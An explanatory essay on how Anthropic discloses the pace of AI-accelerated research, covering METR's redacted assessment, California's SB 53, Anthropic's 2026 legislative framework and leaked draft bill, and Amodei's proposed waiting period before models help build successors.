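Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended heavily on them. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

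Readers of the February risk report got less than readers in November, who could at least see where the gaps were. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential details because they could help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom Brinsa quotes, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and could help competitors accelerate their own research.

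This is a good argument for keeping methods secret. METR saw data on several stages of training, the computing power that went into each domain, and forecasts for a future model. A competitor that learned which kinds of training had benefited enough to justify extra computing power could prioritize the same ones almost at once. That would speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow down, so secrecy serves safety as well as commercial interests. But either motive would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one was decisive in a given case.

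The argument for redaction is much weaker for aggregate ratios. Learning that a company's research is twice as fast doesn't show a competitor how to speed up its own. The competitor might learn that automating research is worth more investment, but Anthropic has been announcing that for months by publishing its 26% figure and its 45-fold rise in code. Narrower ratios reveal more. If a company disclosed that one stage of training had become three times as efficient in a year, competitors would know where to look for the improvement. Anyone who can estimate a company's total computing power can also convert a percentage of it into an absolute amount.

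Anthropic seems to accept some version of this, since it let METR publish the 1.9, the 80% and the overall estimate. Its treatment of the 1.97 is harder to defend, because it left that figure out of the public report in August but let METR publish it in November. It's hard to see what a competitor could have done with the figure in August, though it may have become less sensitive by November.

Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind it.

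The redacted evidence may be less decisive than its absence suggests. METR's overall range of about 1.3 to 3 is only slightly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 it got by varying the benchmark analysis, though the two ranges express different kinds of uncertainty. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. Someone who read all of it might still disagree with METR about what caused the acceleration. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

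More people could examine the evidence without Anthropic publishing it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them because the assessment would not have been available otherwise, and he suggests that Congress obtain the full version. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting, which would work similarly. Either approach could let a second group of qualified readers test METR's interpretation while the training methods stayed secret.

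## Which disclosures does Anthropic want the law to require?

No law requires Anthropic to publish the share of its research that Claude leads or to let METR's staff look through its records. Anthropic has asked for other kinds of mandatory disclosure since 2025, and its requests have become stricter as its models have improved. The requests appear in four texts: a proposal from July 2025, a California law that Anthropic endorsed that September, a framework from June 2026, and an outline that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. In the first three, who is covered depends partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

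| Text | Who has to report | Internal use | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency framework, July 2025 | The largest developers, judged partly by computing power; Anthropic's example cut-offs were about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly R&D or capital spending | Not named | Not named |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Confidential summaries to a state office, normally every three months | Not named |
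| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI R&D | Public reports every six months, but only on "substantially riskier" internal models | Automated R&D is one of four risks; no figure required |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Frontier developers | A risk assessment at each new internal deployment | A waiting period to limit it |

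### Safety plans and SB 53

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed legally requiring practices that the big developers already followed. A developer would have to publish its plan for assessing and reducing serious risks, certify that it was following the plan, and publish a system card whenever it deployed a model. The plan would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and harm from models acting on their own against their developers' intentions. Anthropic also wanted the law to forbid lying about compliance, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover an employee who reported the lie. The announcement did not specify a fine.

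Anthropic argued against anything more rigid than a simple duty to disclose because methods of testing models go out of date within months. A technical standard written into a statute would soon require tests for the wrong things. A duty to disclose would stay useful for longer, and it would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures once models became more powerful.

The 2025 proposal would require a system card only at deployment, which is a weakness for anyone interested in research speed. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Under the proposal, Anthropic would not have had to give outsiders any document about the model during that time, although its staff could already have been using it to build the next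 one.

SB 53 partly closes this gap. It requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ...", according to the wording reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Because the duty concerns catastrophic risk, a company whose research had doubled in speed would have to disclose this only if the speedup appeared in its risk assessment.

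The public doesn't see these summaries, which Anthropic described as confidential in its endorsement. They may not be shared widely within government either. A clause in the law, as published by Counsel Stack, lets state officials forward incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't mention the summaries on internal use.

The bill was tougher before its final amendments. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they removed a provision on risk assessments for internally used models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for Anthropic.

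Anthropic preferred a single federal law to a patchwork of state ones, but it endorsed California's SB 53 because it expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on a law. It also liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure, whereas SB 1047, the state's failed bill of the previous year, had prescribed technical measures. It worried that without a law, competition could put developers under growing pressure to cut back their safety work and disclosures. Anthropic wanted the law to require more detail on tests than SB 53 did, and to let regulators update the rules.

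Anthropic did not ask for any required disclosures about automated research. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that its plan under the new law addresses cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. That policy contains its threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, and Anthropic can change it at any time.

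### From transparency to binding rules

By June 2026 Anthropic thought disclosure was no longer enough, though Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still defended it as the right first step. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or might misbehave on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argued that a law written then could easily have produced pointless compliance work and missed the real risks. Disclosure would provide evidence that legislators could later use to write narrower and better rules. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, and later New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

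Amodei thought "later" had now come, mostly because of Mythos Preview. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now compared frontier models to aircraft. He said that qualified outsiders should test the models, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

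This is a reasonable account of cyber risk, where the evidence had arrived. It would be a stretch to apply it to automated research.

None of the disclosure laws Anthropic had backed required a measurement of research speed. In Amodei's sequence, evidence comes first and precise rules follow, so the first step had not yet been taken for this risk.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, does name it. Automated R&D is the fourth risk on the list, after biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it counts insofar as it could accelerate or amplify the other three. Developers would owe several things:

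- a public risk report at least every six months, covering what the models can do, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains;
- a system card for each general release that is materially more capable or has materially weaker safeguards;
- a report to a government agency within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident;
- regular access for at least one independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.

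Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, which addresses the weakness of California's $1 million cap. Anthropic wrote that Congress should not pre-empt, or override, state laws unless it passes a law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the federal law should override state laws only on the specific functions it takes over.

### What the June rules would reveal about research speed

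The June framework would require a developer to summarise what its models can do in automated R&D and assess the remaining risk. It would not require figures for uplift, pace of progress or code share. Anthropic's August risk report already went further than the framework would require by including a figure ("not yet by a factor of 2").

The framework's requirements for internal models are looser still. Risk reports must cover every model the developer offers to customers, but an internal model only if it is "substantially riskier", a judgment the developer initially makes itself. An unreleased model that is slightly better at research than the public one would not seem substantially riskier on its own, yet thousands of copies working for months could greatly speed up development of the next model. The framework separately asks developers to consider the risks of internal deployment "as appropriate",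 which leaves them the same discretion.

Six months is also a long time between reports. A model that finishes training the week after one report could help build its successor for nearly six months before the next is due. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, it makes about as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year. Anthropic wrote that reports may need to come more often if progress accelerates.

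The framework's most demanding requirement is that public information should be enough for readers to follow most of the reasoning and reach "a similar overall conclusion" about the risk as someone who has seen everything. But developers may redact trade secrets, as long as they remove only what is necessary and say what kind of information is missing. Anthropic doesn't explain which rule takes precedence when readers need a trade secret to reach that conclusion.

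The rule covers developers' own reports, but METR's redacted report of November 2026, an evaluator's assessment, is still a good test case. It would fail the rule's requirement about reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A reader could probably reach a similar conclusion about pace, because the published benchmark analysis alone points to about the same figure as METR's overall estimate. On the cause of the speed-up and on future bottlenecks, the reader mostly has to rely on METR's judgment. Those two questions matter more for risk, because a doubling that came from hiring would level off when hiring did, while one that came from AI could lead to further speed-ups. Trusting METR's verdict shouldn't count as reaching a similar conclusion, since any report with a published verdict would then pass.

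Anthropic's August report shows a different gap in the rule. According to METR, the public version described the level of risk accurately but understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the June standard would cover only errors about risk.

One provision would require the evaluator's review to cover whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. This would clearly improve on current practice, since METR did not check this for the February 2026 risk report.

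### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft was weaker than the framework in several places. The framework had warned against "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and had suggested preventing it with licences, ratings and random assignment. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them.

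Hashim says the draft has some useful provisions on automated R&D. But according to TechSpot, the government could ask a court to block a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from its developer's control, not over runaway research alone.

The draft would also have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. That would presumably have ended California's quarterly summaries on internal use, the only compulsory reports on internal use then in force. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on pre-emption. In a reply quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, but thought common federal standards made sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. Disclosure is therefore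 one of the areas where Anthropic is most willing to see federal law replace state law. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Cimino had set as the condition for pre-emption.

### The November principles and the waiting period

Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a stronger law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole.

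The rule on risk assessments drops the June text's filter for internal models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Assessments would therefore be triggered by the events that create the risk instead of a six-month schedule. None of the five headings requires companies to publish how fast their research is going, though it is hard to see how a government could limit that speed unless companies reported it to the government.

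The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to help build the next. Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow.

The length of the wait matters because it limits how often a new model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four such rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. A new generation now takes months, so a two-week wait barely slows development, and staff can keep using the previous model in the meantime. A 60- or 90-day wait would start to limit the pace if generations began to arrive every few weeks, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent.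 It wouldn't limit how large an improvement each round brings.

A waiting period also requires someone outside the company to know when training ended, whether the model advanced the frontier, and what staff used it for afterwards. No earlier text required developers to disclose this. A developer that improved a model in many small steps could argue that no single step counted. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records could check this, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

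Amodei also changed his position on pre-emption. He wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield a company from liability (quoted with approval in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A week later he admitted that the leaked draft's pre-emption clause had been too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

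### Objections to Anthropic as the author of the rules

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The complaint about start-ups is weak, because every text in the table has a threshold that exempts them.

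The thresholds don't remove the broader suspicion that the rules favour Anthropic over its large rivals. Anthropic itself said that SB 53 would formalise what it already did, and a company that already follows a rule has the least to change. The timing of the June framework also invited suspicion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that Anthropic was then preparing to list its shares, fighting the Pentagon in court and watching Congress negotiate over state AI laws.

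The waiting period fits this theory less well, since the legal version would be four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. Anthropic has also put off the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company in the lead might still welcome a rule that slows everyone equally.

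In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that no industry should shape its own oversight, and that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He thinks bank supervision works because the government places the supervisors in banks and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

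Anthropic's proposals meet part of this. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. The June framework only suggests pooled funding, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can take a job with a developer. When Anthropic turned the framework into a bill, it let evaluators vouch for themselves. Karpf wrote a month before the leak, and the draft is fairly good evidence for his side.

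The third complaint concerns Anthropic's own promises. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited its decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei says pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not get ahead and because he believes AI can be built safely. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his December reply to a critic, he insisted that Anthropic will support the five principles it has named.

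The February decision makes it harder to rely on that assurance or on the 14-day wait, which Anthropic chose to adopt and can choose to shorten. The decision also supports Anthropic's argument, made shortly before SB 53 took effect, that companies can abandon voluntary commitments as competition intensifies and that a law makes this harder.
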